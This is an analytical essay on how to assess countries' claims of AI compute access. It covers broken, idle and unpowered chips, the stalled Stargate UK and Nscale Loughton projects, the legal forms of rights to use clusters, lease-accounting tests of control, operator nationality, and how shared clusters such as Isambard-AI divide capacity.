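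Operators take chips out of service for maintenance, for example to update software or clean the cooling system. They can schedule this work, so a tenant can ask in advance how many hours a month it will take.

Operators publish few measurements of these losses. Epoch AI's figure for average power use, 60–80% of capacity, cannot replace the 90% in the formula, because a site that draws 70% of its capacity might have many broken chips or might have working chips that some customers left idle. The 76% occupancy rate at Horinger reflects a different loss, from empty racks.

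The percentage also depends on the denominator. Country A's 40,500 usable chips are 68% of the 60,000 installed, so a claimed 60,000-chip cluster would fall short of the 80% that Epoch AI requires for its "Existing" label. If the owner claimed only the 45,000 powered chips, the same cluster would qualify at 90%. A percentage given without its denominator can therefore make an unfinished site look nearly complete.

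### Capacity that nobody is using

The table lists 10,500 idle chips and 4,500 broken ones. Only the broken ones reduce the number of chips Country A could offer, because a user could start a job on an idle chip today if the operator allowed it. An analyst who subtracts both groups will conclude that Country A can offer 30,000 chips, when it could offer 40,500.

Idle chips are not always available to other users. Nscale's customers sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A customer may leave its chips idle for weeks and still be entitled to all of them the next day. Other chips are idle because the jobs waiting to run need more connected chips than are free. If 5,000 free chips are scattered around a cluster, a job that needs 8,000 connected chips cannot start, but hundreds of small jobs could.

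The distinction affects what a government should do. Broken chips need repairs, and unpowered chips need a substation. If chips are idle because universities cannot afford them, buying more will only leave more chips idle, whereas a subsidy or a lower price could bring them into use within days. The usual single figure doesn't show these differences. Country A's users occupy 74% of its usable chips but only 30% of its announced chips. A critic could use the 30% figure to argue that the country has far more compute than it needs, even though most of the other 70% does not exist, has no power or does not work.

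Country A's usable chips could supply about 355 million chip-hours a year. Users would take 263 million and leave 92 million unused. Idle chip-hours cannot be stored, so those 92 million are lost even if demand doubles the next year.

### Stargate UK

Britain made several large compute announcements in September 2025, and each later stalled or succeeded at a different stage. Stargate UK, a partnership of OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, stalled first. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. Offtake is an agreement to buy what a project produces, so OpenAI was promising to consider a purchase. It described the result as "sovereign capacity" for public services, research, national security and regulated industries such as finance.

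The hedge soon disappeared from accounts of the plan. Three days later, RCR Wireless News' *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners* (2025) described "an initial offtake of 8,000 GPUs" in the first quarter, without mentioning that the offtake was only being explored. The following April, The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the project "had planned to deploy 8,000 GPUs". A reader who saw only these later articles would think that the first stage, signing a contract, was complete.

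The location was also uncertain. The partners expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, near Newcastle in north-east England, which has about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. At about 2.1 kilowatts each, 8,000 chips would need 17 megawatts, about half of that capacity. The full 31,000 would need 65 megawatts, so at least about 30 megawatts would have had to come from an expansion or from unnamed sites.

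OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which the first chips were due. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI gave no date. Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses UK Data Centre Due to Energy and Policy Issues* also cites delays in securing grid connections. OpenAI may have had financial reasons too, since Bloomberg notes that it was cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected share sale. The company had only agreed to explore a purchase, so it could pause without breaking any commitment in its announcement.

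### The Nscale site at Loughton

Nscale's project at Loughton, a town in Essex on the edge of London, got further. It had planning permission and a large customer, but it has had at least three opening dates. In January 2025 Nscale promised a 50-megawatt site that would open in the last quarter of 2026 and house up to 45,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Capacity's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion*. That many chips would need the 90 megawatts to which Nscale hoped to expand later, so the chip count was for the expanded site and the opening date was for the initial one. In September 2025 the company changed the plan to 23,040 newer GB300 chips, which 50 megawatts can support, starting in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft would use them for Azure, its cloud service.

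In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard. Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 16 March 2026* (2026) support this, giving the planned data centre's address as "Alandale Scaffolding, Langston Road". According to Eastern Eye, Nscale said that month that building would begin in the second quarter of 2026 and that the opening would move to the second quarter of 2027. Computer Weekly's March article on Nscale's funding still gave the original opening date of late 2026, which Nscale had abandoned six months earlier.

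The minutes also show how much a planning file can add to the word "approved". Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* records that the site received outline permission in 2024. But by March Nscale was applying to change the plans. By the town council's figures, the new design had an 8% larger footprint, 50% more height, 55% more volume and 50% more capacity. The permission in place when ministers promoted the project therefore covered a building with about two-thirds of the capacity Nscale now wanted. Councillors objected and asked for a new full application and independently verified evidence that the project would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs.

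Loughton Town Council could only comment on the scheme, because Epping Forest District Council makes the decisions. The town council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 20 July 2026* (2026) show that the district council had approved the larger scheme by then, but that details on archaeology and security still awaited approval. A conventional building started that month would have been ready between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Even with enough electricity, opening in 2027 would have depended on Nscale's modular units.

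Electricity then became the main obstacle. *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 13 July 2026) reported that the site was still waiting for its 90-megawatt connection, which would not be ready for a 2027 opening. Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, an American company, about another source of power. It had raised a $900 million credit facility a few weeks before, and The Next Web's *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* called the bottleneck "physical, not financial". By October, according to ITPro, UK Power Networks was believed to have told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s.

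The same month the Telegraph, another British newspaper, reported that Microsoft had ended its agreement for the site. ITPro attributes the decision to concerns about power, but the Telegraph gave no reason, according to the Reuters account in Hindustan Times, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*. Microsoft told ITPro that "this decision relates to a single site", which nearly confirms the exit but doesn't explain it. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was exploring other sources of power. The project still has planning consent, but it has lost its only customer and may have no grid power for most of a decade. A count based on the September 2025 announcement would credit Britain with 23,040 chips at Loughton, although no chips there are available to run a job.

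### Chips in rented buildings

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, instead installed its chips in Britain in buildings that it rents. A rented data centre already has its land, planning consent, power and walls, so the tenant can skip four of the nine stages and start with chip delivery. Customers can therefore run jobs on CoreWeave's chips, which makes the chips a better basis for a claim of access than anything at Loughton.

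They are poor evidence for a different claim, that foreign investment is giving Britain new data centres. One of the Guardian's criticisms of the government's figures was that "the data centres may not be new". Confusing the two claims can lead to double counting. Suppose one company announces a 20-megawatt building, and two years later a cloud company announces 9,000 chips for the same building. A national total that counts these as separate projects would show twice the capacity that exists. The cloud company also takes up power and space that another customer could have used, so the country gains chips but has less room for the next cluster.

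Nscale also rents space, and Computer Weekly lists leased sites in Slough, Iceland, North Carolina and Norway. *Nscale explained*, an earlier Computer Weekly profile, found that most of the data centre infrastructure Nscale had built was in Norway. We therefore know from the company's 50,000 active chips that a British firm has AI compute, but not how many of those chips are in Britain.

### The government's reply

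Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered the criticism in March 2026 in an interview for City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. Narayan argued that the government's figures describe a pipeline of projects at different stages, and that nobody was claiming to operate "sixty-eight billion or whatever" of data centres today. Developers need time to hire people, prepare the site and build before they can start operating.

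The reply is reasonable on timing. A conventional data centre takes two to three years to build, so an empty site six months after an announcement does not show that the announcement was false. The scaffolding yard at Loughton was damaging mainly because the opening was only a year away.

But a pipeline total is useful only if readers can see the stage of each project, and the headline figure was a sum of money that didn't show how much of the pipeline had a signed contract, a grid connection or a finished building. Narayan did offer some evidence of progress, citing "live data centres in Lancashire" (City AM may have misheard Lanarkshire, in Scotland) and construction in the north-east. But the minister gave no operator, address or number of chips in the published interview, so an outsider would have to identify a site before checking it by any of the methods in the previous section.

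In September 2025 Nscale committed to up to 58,640 chips in Britain. That total equals the sum of 23,040 at Loughton, the 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually have taken for Stargate UK, and 4,600 for an Nvidia marketplace that gives developers access to compute. Within seven months OpenAI had paused its part, and within thirteen months Loughton had lost its customer and its prospect of early grid power. Those two projects accounted for 54,040 chips, or 92% of the commitment. RCR Wireless News gives no site or opening date for the other 4,600.

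## Who holds the right to use a cluster

Country A has 40,500 usable chips, but only those with a right to use the chips can run jobs on them. Suppose a foreign AI company rents 60% of them, or 24,300 chips. That leaves 16,200 for everyone else, or at most 142 million chip-hours a year. Local users may get fewer than 16,200 chips, because the operator could rent the remaining chips to a second foreign company unless a local body has a right to them.

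### Five forms of right

A right to use compute usually takes one of five forms. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Form of right | What the holder can demand | What the holder still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Possession of the chips and the choice of who uses them | Often the building, the power supply and the staff |
| Lease of identified machines | Use of particular chips until the lease ends | The right to sell the chips or keep them afterwards |
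| Contract for a quantity of service | An agreed number of chips or chip-hours, of an agreed type | A claim to any particular machine |
| Cloud credits | Payment of compute bills up to a fixed sum | A promise that any chips will be free |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually no more than further talks | Chips, a price and a delivery date |

The order reflects legal strength, not who can use the chips now. If an owner leases out all its chips for five years, only the tenant can run jobs on them during that time. If Country A's government owned the whole cluster, it would collect rent on the 24,300 chips but couldn't use them until the foreign company left.

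One company can hold several kinds of rights to compute at once. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure, according to the confidential prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About $161 billion of that is for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, and the leases for Google's TPU chips run for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Another $252.5 billion is for services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Up to $84.5 billion would go to xAI, under agreements that can largely be cancelled at 90 days' notice. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also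 signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. Counting every signed lease as compute would include a great deal that Anthropic can't use yet.

The dollar value of a large service contract is easy to misread as an amount of compute. Anthropic must pay Google at least $111.1 billion by July 2033 "regardless of usage", and must make up any shortfall. An outsider can't tell from this payment commitment how many chips Google must supply, and a higher price per chip-hour would mean less compute for the same money. Nvidia has an even looser arrangement with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a deal that requires Nvidia, through 2032, to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's other customers don't use, so Nvidia gets fewer chips when CoreWeave sells more to others.

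Lawyers often call the service form "GPU as a service". A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS contracts, capital and compute in the AI infrastructure boom* defines it as on-demand access to high-end chips for customers who neither buy nor operate the hardware. It suits a university that wants results but doesn't want to run a machine room.

Credits are a weaker right because they entitle the holder to money rather than chips. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund supports companies with compute costs between $100,000 and $5 million, according to Mondaq's *Canada's AI compute strategy*. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $5 million would buy 2 million chip-hours, roughly what SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. But the company still has to find a supplier with chips available, and if the price doubled, it would get half as many hours.

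A memorandum of understanding generally records what the parties hope to do. OpenAI's promise to "explore offtake" in Britain had about the same force. Lawyers sometimes put binding clauses in a memorandum, for example on confidentiality or exclusive negotiation, so the title alone doesn't settle whether a document is binding. A reader should look for a quantity, a price and a remedy if one side fails to perform, because a document with none of them doesn't secure any compute.

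Construction on a site is not evidence that anyone has a right to use it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that lenders increasingly finance sites that have power but no letter of intent or contract from a customer. It also reports that a campus and the computing business inside it may have different borrowers. A cluster owner's rights may therefore depend on its lender as well as its landlord.

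### Terms to read in a compute contract

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI (signed in May 2025) and Meta (also from 2025), both filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), show what to look for. Both are framework contracts, and the customer places its orders separately.

The right to use a cluster belongs to the body that signed the contract and to anyone else the contract's definitions include. OpenAI's contract also covers its "affiliates", meaning companies that share more than 50% ownership with it. If Country A's science ministry signed the same text, a public university would probably not count as an affiliate, because the ministry does not hold shares in it. The holder can also change under the assignment clause. Either company may transfer the whole OpenAI contract to a buyer in a merger without the other's consent, although a redacted passage follows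 and may narrow this. Under such a clause, a foreign company could buy a local tenant and acquire its right to use the chips.

Both contracts define "reserved instances" as the exclusive use of "a specified amount and type of compute configuration". The amount is in a confidential order form. In OpenAI's case, the order form also prevails over the published main agreement if the two conflict.

Exclusive use means that the supplier may not let anyone else run jobs on the reserved capacity, even while it sits idle. The customer still does not own the hardware. Under its contract with CoreWeave, Meta has no "right, title or interest" in CoreWeave's systems, including those behind a reserved instance. Meta can also buy "bulk credits", which are prepaid credits for on-demand use of CoreWeave's range of chips, without the same promise of exclusive use.

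CoreWeave may replace OpenAI's hardware with something of a similar kind if the change does not delay the service, make it worse or alter the agreed technical specifications. It needs OpenAI's written consent to change the specifications. Meta has less protection here, because CoreWeave need only make commercially reasonable efforts to warn and consult Meta before it changes or removes a feature. A customer with terms like Meta's may reserve one kind of machine and later find the service altered, unless the order form prevents it.

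**Resale.** OpenAI may use CoreWeave's servers to provide services to its own customers, but needs CoreWeave's agreement to rent out or resell the servers themselves. Meta needs its supplier's written approval to rent out or distribute the service. Under either contract's terms, a government that rented a cluster to hand out chip-hours to universities and start-ups would need the supplier's permission, unless it had negotiated a wider clause.

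OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is for "bare metal", meaning that OpenAI gets whole servers and manages the software on them. OpenAI decides which of its staff can log in and what they run, while CoreWeave maintains the machines and can cut off OpenAI's account in certain cases. Under a managed service, the supplier would also handle much of the software and could see more of what the customer does.

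### A test of control from accounting

Accountants need to know whether a customer controls a machine or only buys a service, because most leases have to appear on the customer's balance sheet. The international standard for this, IFRS 16, has a test that works well for compute. Under IFRS Foundation's *Definition of a Lease* (2023), a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. Applied to a cluster, this becomes three questions:

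1. Is there an identified asset? A contract can name the machines, or the supplier can identify them in practice when it hands them over. The answer is no if the supplier has a real right to swap them throughout the contract, meaning that it is able to and would gain financially by doing so. A right to replace broken machines doesn't count.
2. Does the customer get substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset?
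3. Does the customer direct how and for what purpose the asset is used?

If all three answers are yes, the customer controls the machines for the term.

Under one possible contract, the operator assigns the foreign company in Country A 24,300 chips by serial number, in separate halls, and may replace a chip only if it fails. The company decides what to run and can leave the chips idle. The answer to all three questions is yes, so the company controls those chips.

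In the second case, the operator promises capacity equal to 24,300 chips, but chooses the machines from the whole cluster and moves jobs around to fill gaps. The company has no identified asset, because its share isn't physically separate and 60% is not substantially all of the cluster. The operator controls all 40,500 chips and owes the company a service. IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* treats an undersea cable the same way. A customer has a lease if the contract specifies three fibres, but not if it only promises capacity equal to three of the cable's fifteen.

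Either contract leaves 16,200 chips for others, but the contracts differ in who decides which chips those are. If a hospital needed a particular hall, the operator could clear it under the pooled contract by moving the company's jobs, but under the first contract the operator would have to ask the company.

Under the test, a customer can also control machines that someone else runs day to day. In another of the standard's examples, a customer buys all the output of a power plant for ten years and tells the supplier when to run it. The supplier operates and maintains the plant, but the customer controls its use. The customer would not control the plant's use if the contract fixed the quantity and timing of the power in advance. By analogy, a ministry that rented an entire cluster from a foreign operator could pass the test if it chose the jobs and could change them later.

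Real contracts are harder to classify. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave calls reserved instances a service, but they could count as a lease because OpenAI has exclusive use of them and chooses the jobs. That depends on whether CoreWeave could profitably swap the machines, and on an order form that outsiders can't read. If the customer can't readily tell whether the supplier has a real right to substitute machines, the standard requires it to presume that the supplier doesn't. Companies also classify similar arrangements differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) reports that PayPal included data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block put the cost of similar facilities under product development. A lease in a company's accounts is therefore useful evidence that it controls a cluster, but the absence of one is only weak evidence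 that it doesn't.

The standard was written for balance sheets, and it leaves out some things a government would care about. It treats a supplier's limits on use, such as a ban on carrying explosives in a rented rail car, as "protective rights" that do not stop the customer from controlling the asset. A ban on military work would probably fall in the same category, so an accountant would still record a lease even if a defence ministry could not use the chips. The test also does not cover whether a foreign government could order the supplier to cut off access.

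### Where to find the contracts

Securities filings are the best public source, because companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose important contracts and face penalties for misleading investors. Companies may black out some terms, as CoreWeave did with its liability caps and notice periods, but filings by the other side of a deal can fill gaps. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus sites, or $45 billion over three years. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed in its own prospectus that it might spend up to $84.5 billion with xAI through 2029. The companies may have expanded the deal between the two filings, or the larger figure may include optional purchases. Neither passage gives a number of chips.

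Totals are less reliable than individual contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the public version of Anthropic's filing, from 26 October 2026, redacts the company's total committed spending. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen.

The procurement notice is the first document to check for a public body. Many governments must publish one when they award a large contract, and it usually names the buyer and supplier and gives the deal's value and length. It may not give the number of chips. A freedom of information request can ask for the contract itself. Agencies often withhold prices as commercially sensitive, so it helps to also ask narrower questions, such as whether there is a minimum quantity, whether the supplier may substitute machines, and which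 bodies may use the service. Even a refusal on commercial grounds normally confirms that the agency holds a contract. Freedom of information laws generally don't cover private companies.

When a contract's text is secret, it is safest to assume the claimant has the weakest right that fits the evidence. "Access to 20,000 chips" in a press release could mean anything from ownership to a memorandum. A landlord's statement that a company has leased 20 megawatts shows that the company has a right to space and power, and may indicate a maximum number of chips, but it doesn't show that the chips have arrived. The significance of missing public records depends on the claimant. OpenAI and CoreWeave agreed to keep even the existence of their contract confidential, so a lack of public records is weak evidence against a private deal. A ministry that claims a large reserved share but has published no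 award notice, budget line or rules for applicants deserves more suspicion.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

The main attempt to answer this question for many countries at once is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by researchers at RAND, CNAS and elsewhere. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. For each country they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, ran ordinary searches if the answer was unclear, and checked the entries by hand. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The projects include existing and planned sites, with a combined investment of $360 billion. Few projects disclosed a chip count, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

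| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| Same country as the project | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American firms ran few projects, but they ran the expensive ones. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. The researchers then combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States:

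`0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76`

By one estimate, the American government could have a legal claim over about 76% of the world's compute, either because the compute is on American soil or because an American company operates it.

The table's biggest weakness is its last row, the projects without an identified operator. American companies' share by value would be 48% if they ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%. The researchers think operators are missing partly because some planned sites have not announced one.

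The wording of the search question may also have skewed the sample. It included "sovereign compute projects" and gave "partnerships with large companies" as an example, so the search would tend to find well-publicised deals with big cloud companies and miss small private clusters. The 54% figure comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that serve the biggest technology companies, so it may not hold for all compute. The study's definition of an operator also includes both companies that run a building and companies that provide cloud services. Equinix, for example, is on its list of American operators, but much of its business is renting space to customers who bring their own servers and usually decide who can log in to them.

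The paper's headline figure, that foreign companies operated about 53% of investment value, should be about 49%. The 53% is the sum of the American and Chinese shares, but the Chinese share includes Chinese firms inside China, which are not foreign there. Outside China, Chinese firms account for only 1%. The main finding still holds that a data centre in a country often has a foreign operator, and that the most expensive ones usually do where the operator is known. The study can't support a precise percentage for any one country.

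### Location or the operator's home state

On one view, a cluster belongs to the country that hosts it, whatever the contract says. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and in practice the host government can inspect the building, cut its power or seize the chips.

The opposing view relies on a second principle, that a state may regulate its own nationals and companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An operator's home government may also be able to order it to close a customer's account in another country. But the 775-project study distinguishes a legal claim from actual control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

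A host country that seized a foreign operator's cluster would get the chips but might lose the software, the technical staff and the supply of spare parts. Hosting a cluster therefore mostly lets a country stop others from using it, which is easier than using it itself. Location counts for much more in a claim of access if a local body also owns the chips and has engineers who can run them. The same is true on a smaller scale in one of the IFRS examples, where a telecoms company installs servers on its customer's premises but decides how they work, so the customer does not control them.

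*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that sell "sovereign" AI with the Western oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Concession agreements gave the oil companies exclusive rights to land and left host states with formal authority over territory they did not fully control. The paper argues that buyers of sovereign AI products could become vulnerable in a similar way, though it notes that the comparison is imperfect because the oil companies came to obtain a resource and the AI companies come to supply one. The history can also support the case that a cluster's location matters, since host governments eventually nationalised much of that oil. But an oil field can produce for decades after a takeover, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

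The *Program guide* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, requires a publicly funded supercomputer to be in Canada and to keep operational control and decision-making there. Canadians must have the core equipment "owned or contractually controlled", according to *Canada launches AI SCIP* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, so a strong enough contract can replace ownership. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, notes that a Canadian body must also control access to the machine, but that foreign-made components are acceptable. These requirements are a more useful test than location alone, although they leave Canada dependent on foreign chipmakers.

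### Chips that a country's firms hold abroad

The 775-project study left out the United States, so it missed foreign companies with chips there, such as Core42, the G42 subsidiary that helps run Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud. In December 2024, Core42 agreed to lease more than 70 megawatts from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf at its Lake Mariner site in New York State, according to The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Signs 70 MW AI Hosting Lease to Diversify Bitcoin Mining* (2024). TeraWulf supplies the data halls, and Core42 brings its own clusters. TeraWulf (2026) later gave the leased capacity as 60 megawatts of IT power. The difference is probably power for cooling and other overheads.

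Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings hold 72,000 H100-equivalents. A drone video from 8 May 2026 showed no fans turning at one building, which suggested it was not in use, but Epoch AI lists both as operational in July. Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported in May that Core42 had taken 20 megawatts in Minneapolis as part of a push to win AI business in the United States.

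The New York chips count as American by location and Emirati by owner. If "the UAE has 72,000 H100-equivalents in New York" is a claim about access, it is true only of Core42, and only while its lease and American law allow. Core42's purpose in Minneapolis suggests that many eventual users will be American companies. The lease does not give Emirati ministries or universities any chip-hours, although the government may have influence over G42 that would not appear in a contract.

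In March 2026 Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, announced that it would deploy 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000, and 28 racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system in the UAE. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the UAE would get 2,016. The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026) presents the deal as a way to strengthen the UAE's control over its most sensitive data. DC Post MEA's *Aleria to deploy NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes governments and national enterprises expanding on infrastructure "they fully own and control".

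That description doesn't fit the chips in the United States well. If Aleria owns them, its government customers probably buy a service, which is two steps below ownership. The United States also has territorial authority over the site, so American courts could reach data that an Emirati agency processed there. The racks in the UAE are better evidence of national control, but they hold far fewer chips.

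The same chips can also be counted twice. In August, Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) reported the expansion as new, with the same 8,640 chips, the same plan for 16,000 and the same 28 racks. An analyst who treated the March and August reports as separate deals would credit Aleria with 17,280 chips in the United States instead of the 8,640 it had announced.

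## Shares, queues and priority on shared clusters

In Country A, 16,200 usable chips remain after the foreign company takes its 24,300. If a contract gives the country's national programmes, such as its research council, 25% of the remainder, they get 4,050 chips, which could supply at most 35.5 million chip-hours a year. How many of those hours reach the country's scientists depends on how the operator divides the cluster when demand exceeds capacity, and on which users it turns away first.

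### Ways to divide a cluster

A fixed share reserves part of a machine for one body. For example, UKRI (2025), Britain's public research funder, ran a national call offering up to 60% of Isambard 3, a Bristol supercomputer that mostly uses ordinary processors instead of AI chips. UKRI put that share at about 1.1 million node-hours over 12 months (a node is one server). However, the operator's guide, Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling*, lists 384 nodes, enough for 3.4 million node-hours a year, so the call offered about a third of the theoretical maximum. Downtime or earlier commitments may explain the gap, but a body that negotiates a share should get the number of hours in writing as well as the percentage.

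A competitive award gives a project a number of chip-hours after reviewers judge its proposal. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) had a budget of up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million, so the budget would cover 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and the organisers sort them into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first. The organisers then choose from the middle tier partly at random until the hours run out, so a good proposal can get nothing.

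An award of hours doesn't let a project use as many chips as it likes at once. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model* says projects should spread their use evenly, and that using a year's allocation in one month is unfair to others. Spread evenly over a year, the largest award in the open access call would keep about 160 chips busy, and that award would not have been enough to train SK Telecom's A.X K1.

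Once a project has been allocated hours, its jobs join a queue. Scheduling software compares the servers and time each job requests with what is free. Isambard-AI limits a job to 24 hours, partly because short jobs are easier to fit into gaps. A training run as long as A.X K1's 73 days would need at least 73 jobs in a row, each saving its work so that the next could continue. Users who can't wait may run small jobs, of up to 16 chips and eight hours, in a separate pool, where each hour uses 1.5 hours of their allocation. The operator can't give a project more time, because outside bodies decide who gets hours and when a project ends, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access*.

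### Who loses capacity first

Commercial clouds rank customers mainly by what they have agreed to pay. Customers with reserved capacity commit to paying for months or years, and the provider holds chips for them. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time, but may find no chips free. Interruptible capacity, which many clouds sell as "spot", is usually the cheapest because the provider can take the chips back at short notice.

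In a shortage, the operator normally stops interruptible jobs first and then refuses new on-demand requests. Reserved customers lose capacity last, in an order set by their contracts. Public machines have a similar order. Under the British open access call, UKRI and the responsible ministry may pause any project, including a university's, to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

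Fixed shares can leave chips idle when the holder has no work for them, but interruptible jobs largely solve this problem. King's College London's *Scheduler policy* lets other researchers run such jobs on the unused capacity of private servers, while the owners keep their priority.

Suppose Country A's operator sells the other 12,150 chips as 8,000 on-demand and 4,150 interruptible. If a cooling fault then takes out 10,000 of the cluster's 40,500 chips, the operator can protect both the foreign company and the national programmes by stopping all the interruptible jobs and most of the on-demand ones. If the fault takes out 20,000 chips, only 20,500 are left for 28,350 reserved chips, and the ranking in the contracts determines who keeps theirs. The table shows how many chips the national programmes would keep, assuming the operator can move jobs freely around the cluster.

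| Terms of the 25% share | After losing 10,000 chips | After losing 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,050 reserved chips, ranked above the foreign company | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| 4,050 reserved chips, ranked equally with it | 4,050 | about 2,930 |
| 4,050 reserved chips, ranked below it | 4,050 | 0 |
| 25% of whatever the foreign company leaves | 1,550 | 0 |
| A right to apply | none guaranteed | none guaranteed |

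All five versions would fit the headline "national programmes receive 25% of remaining capacity". The first four would also supply the same number of chips on a normal day, so a record of normal use would not show which of them the contract contains. Only the contract's priority allocation, which gives some users capacity before others in a shortage, could show that.

### If the share is only a right to apply

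If the national programmes may only apply for time on the 4,050 chips, in competition with companies and foreign universities, the chip-hours they can count on fall from 35.5 million a year to zero. Their actual hours depend on the awards. If Country A's applicants won 30% of the available hours, they would have 10.6 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 1,215 chips.

The ministry also loses control over how the chips are used. With reserved chips, it could put all 4,050 on one training run and give them to a hospital project the next month. With a right to apply, a panel chooses the projects, may cap each award and may require even use over the year. A laboratory would struggle to hire engineers for a large model before it knew whether the panel had chosen its project. The ministry's legal position is also weaker, because an operator that fails to supply reserved chips has broken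 its contract, while a panel that rejects every national proposal may have followed its rules.

Competition can still be the better way to distribute public money. It gives hours to strong proposals, while a fixed share may support weak ones only because of the institution they come from. But a government that chooses competition should count the hours its researchers have won, since the size of the pool is only an upper limit on what they could win.

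### Britain's promises and records

Eligibility rules and stated plans are weak evidence of access, because a programme can invite everyone to apply even when it has no free chips. A call for applications that states how many compute hours are available is better evidence, and a list of awards is better still because it shows who received time. The strongest evidence is a record of the hours each group used and how long its jobs waited. Scheduling software normally logs both, so a public operator could easily publish them.

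Britain's AI Research Resource is free to use and began with two machines, Isambard-AI and a smaller one in Cambridge called Dawn. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. It also guaranteed "dedicated" access for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for risks, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each would decide how to divide its own capacity, which gives it more control than an ordinary applicant has, but the roadmap gives no percentage, chip count or number of hours for either.

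Chip counts are well documented because Parliament can ask for them. In February, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Lords that a £36 million investment would expand Dawn sixfold by spring 2026. In a written answer on 27 April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put Isambard-AI at about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn at about 1,024 Intel chips, both unchanged since July 2025, so the expansion had not happened by then. A UKRI call for small projects now offers time on Isambard-AI and a machine called Zenith. Zenith may be the expanded Dawn, but the name alone does not show that the promised chips have been delivered.

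The record of use is less exact. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call attracted more demand than it could meet. The director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing described the machine as "full all the time" in the centre's anniversary podcast, *Node to Node*. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives total use only as "millions of GPU hours". Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million chip-hours a year, so "millions" could mean 5% of the maximum or nearly all of it.

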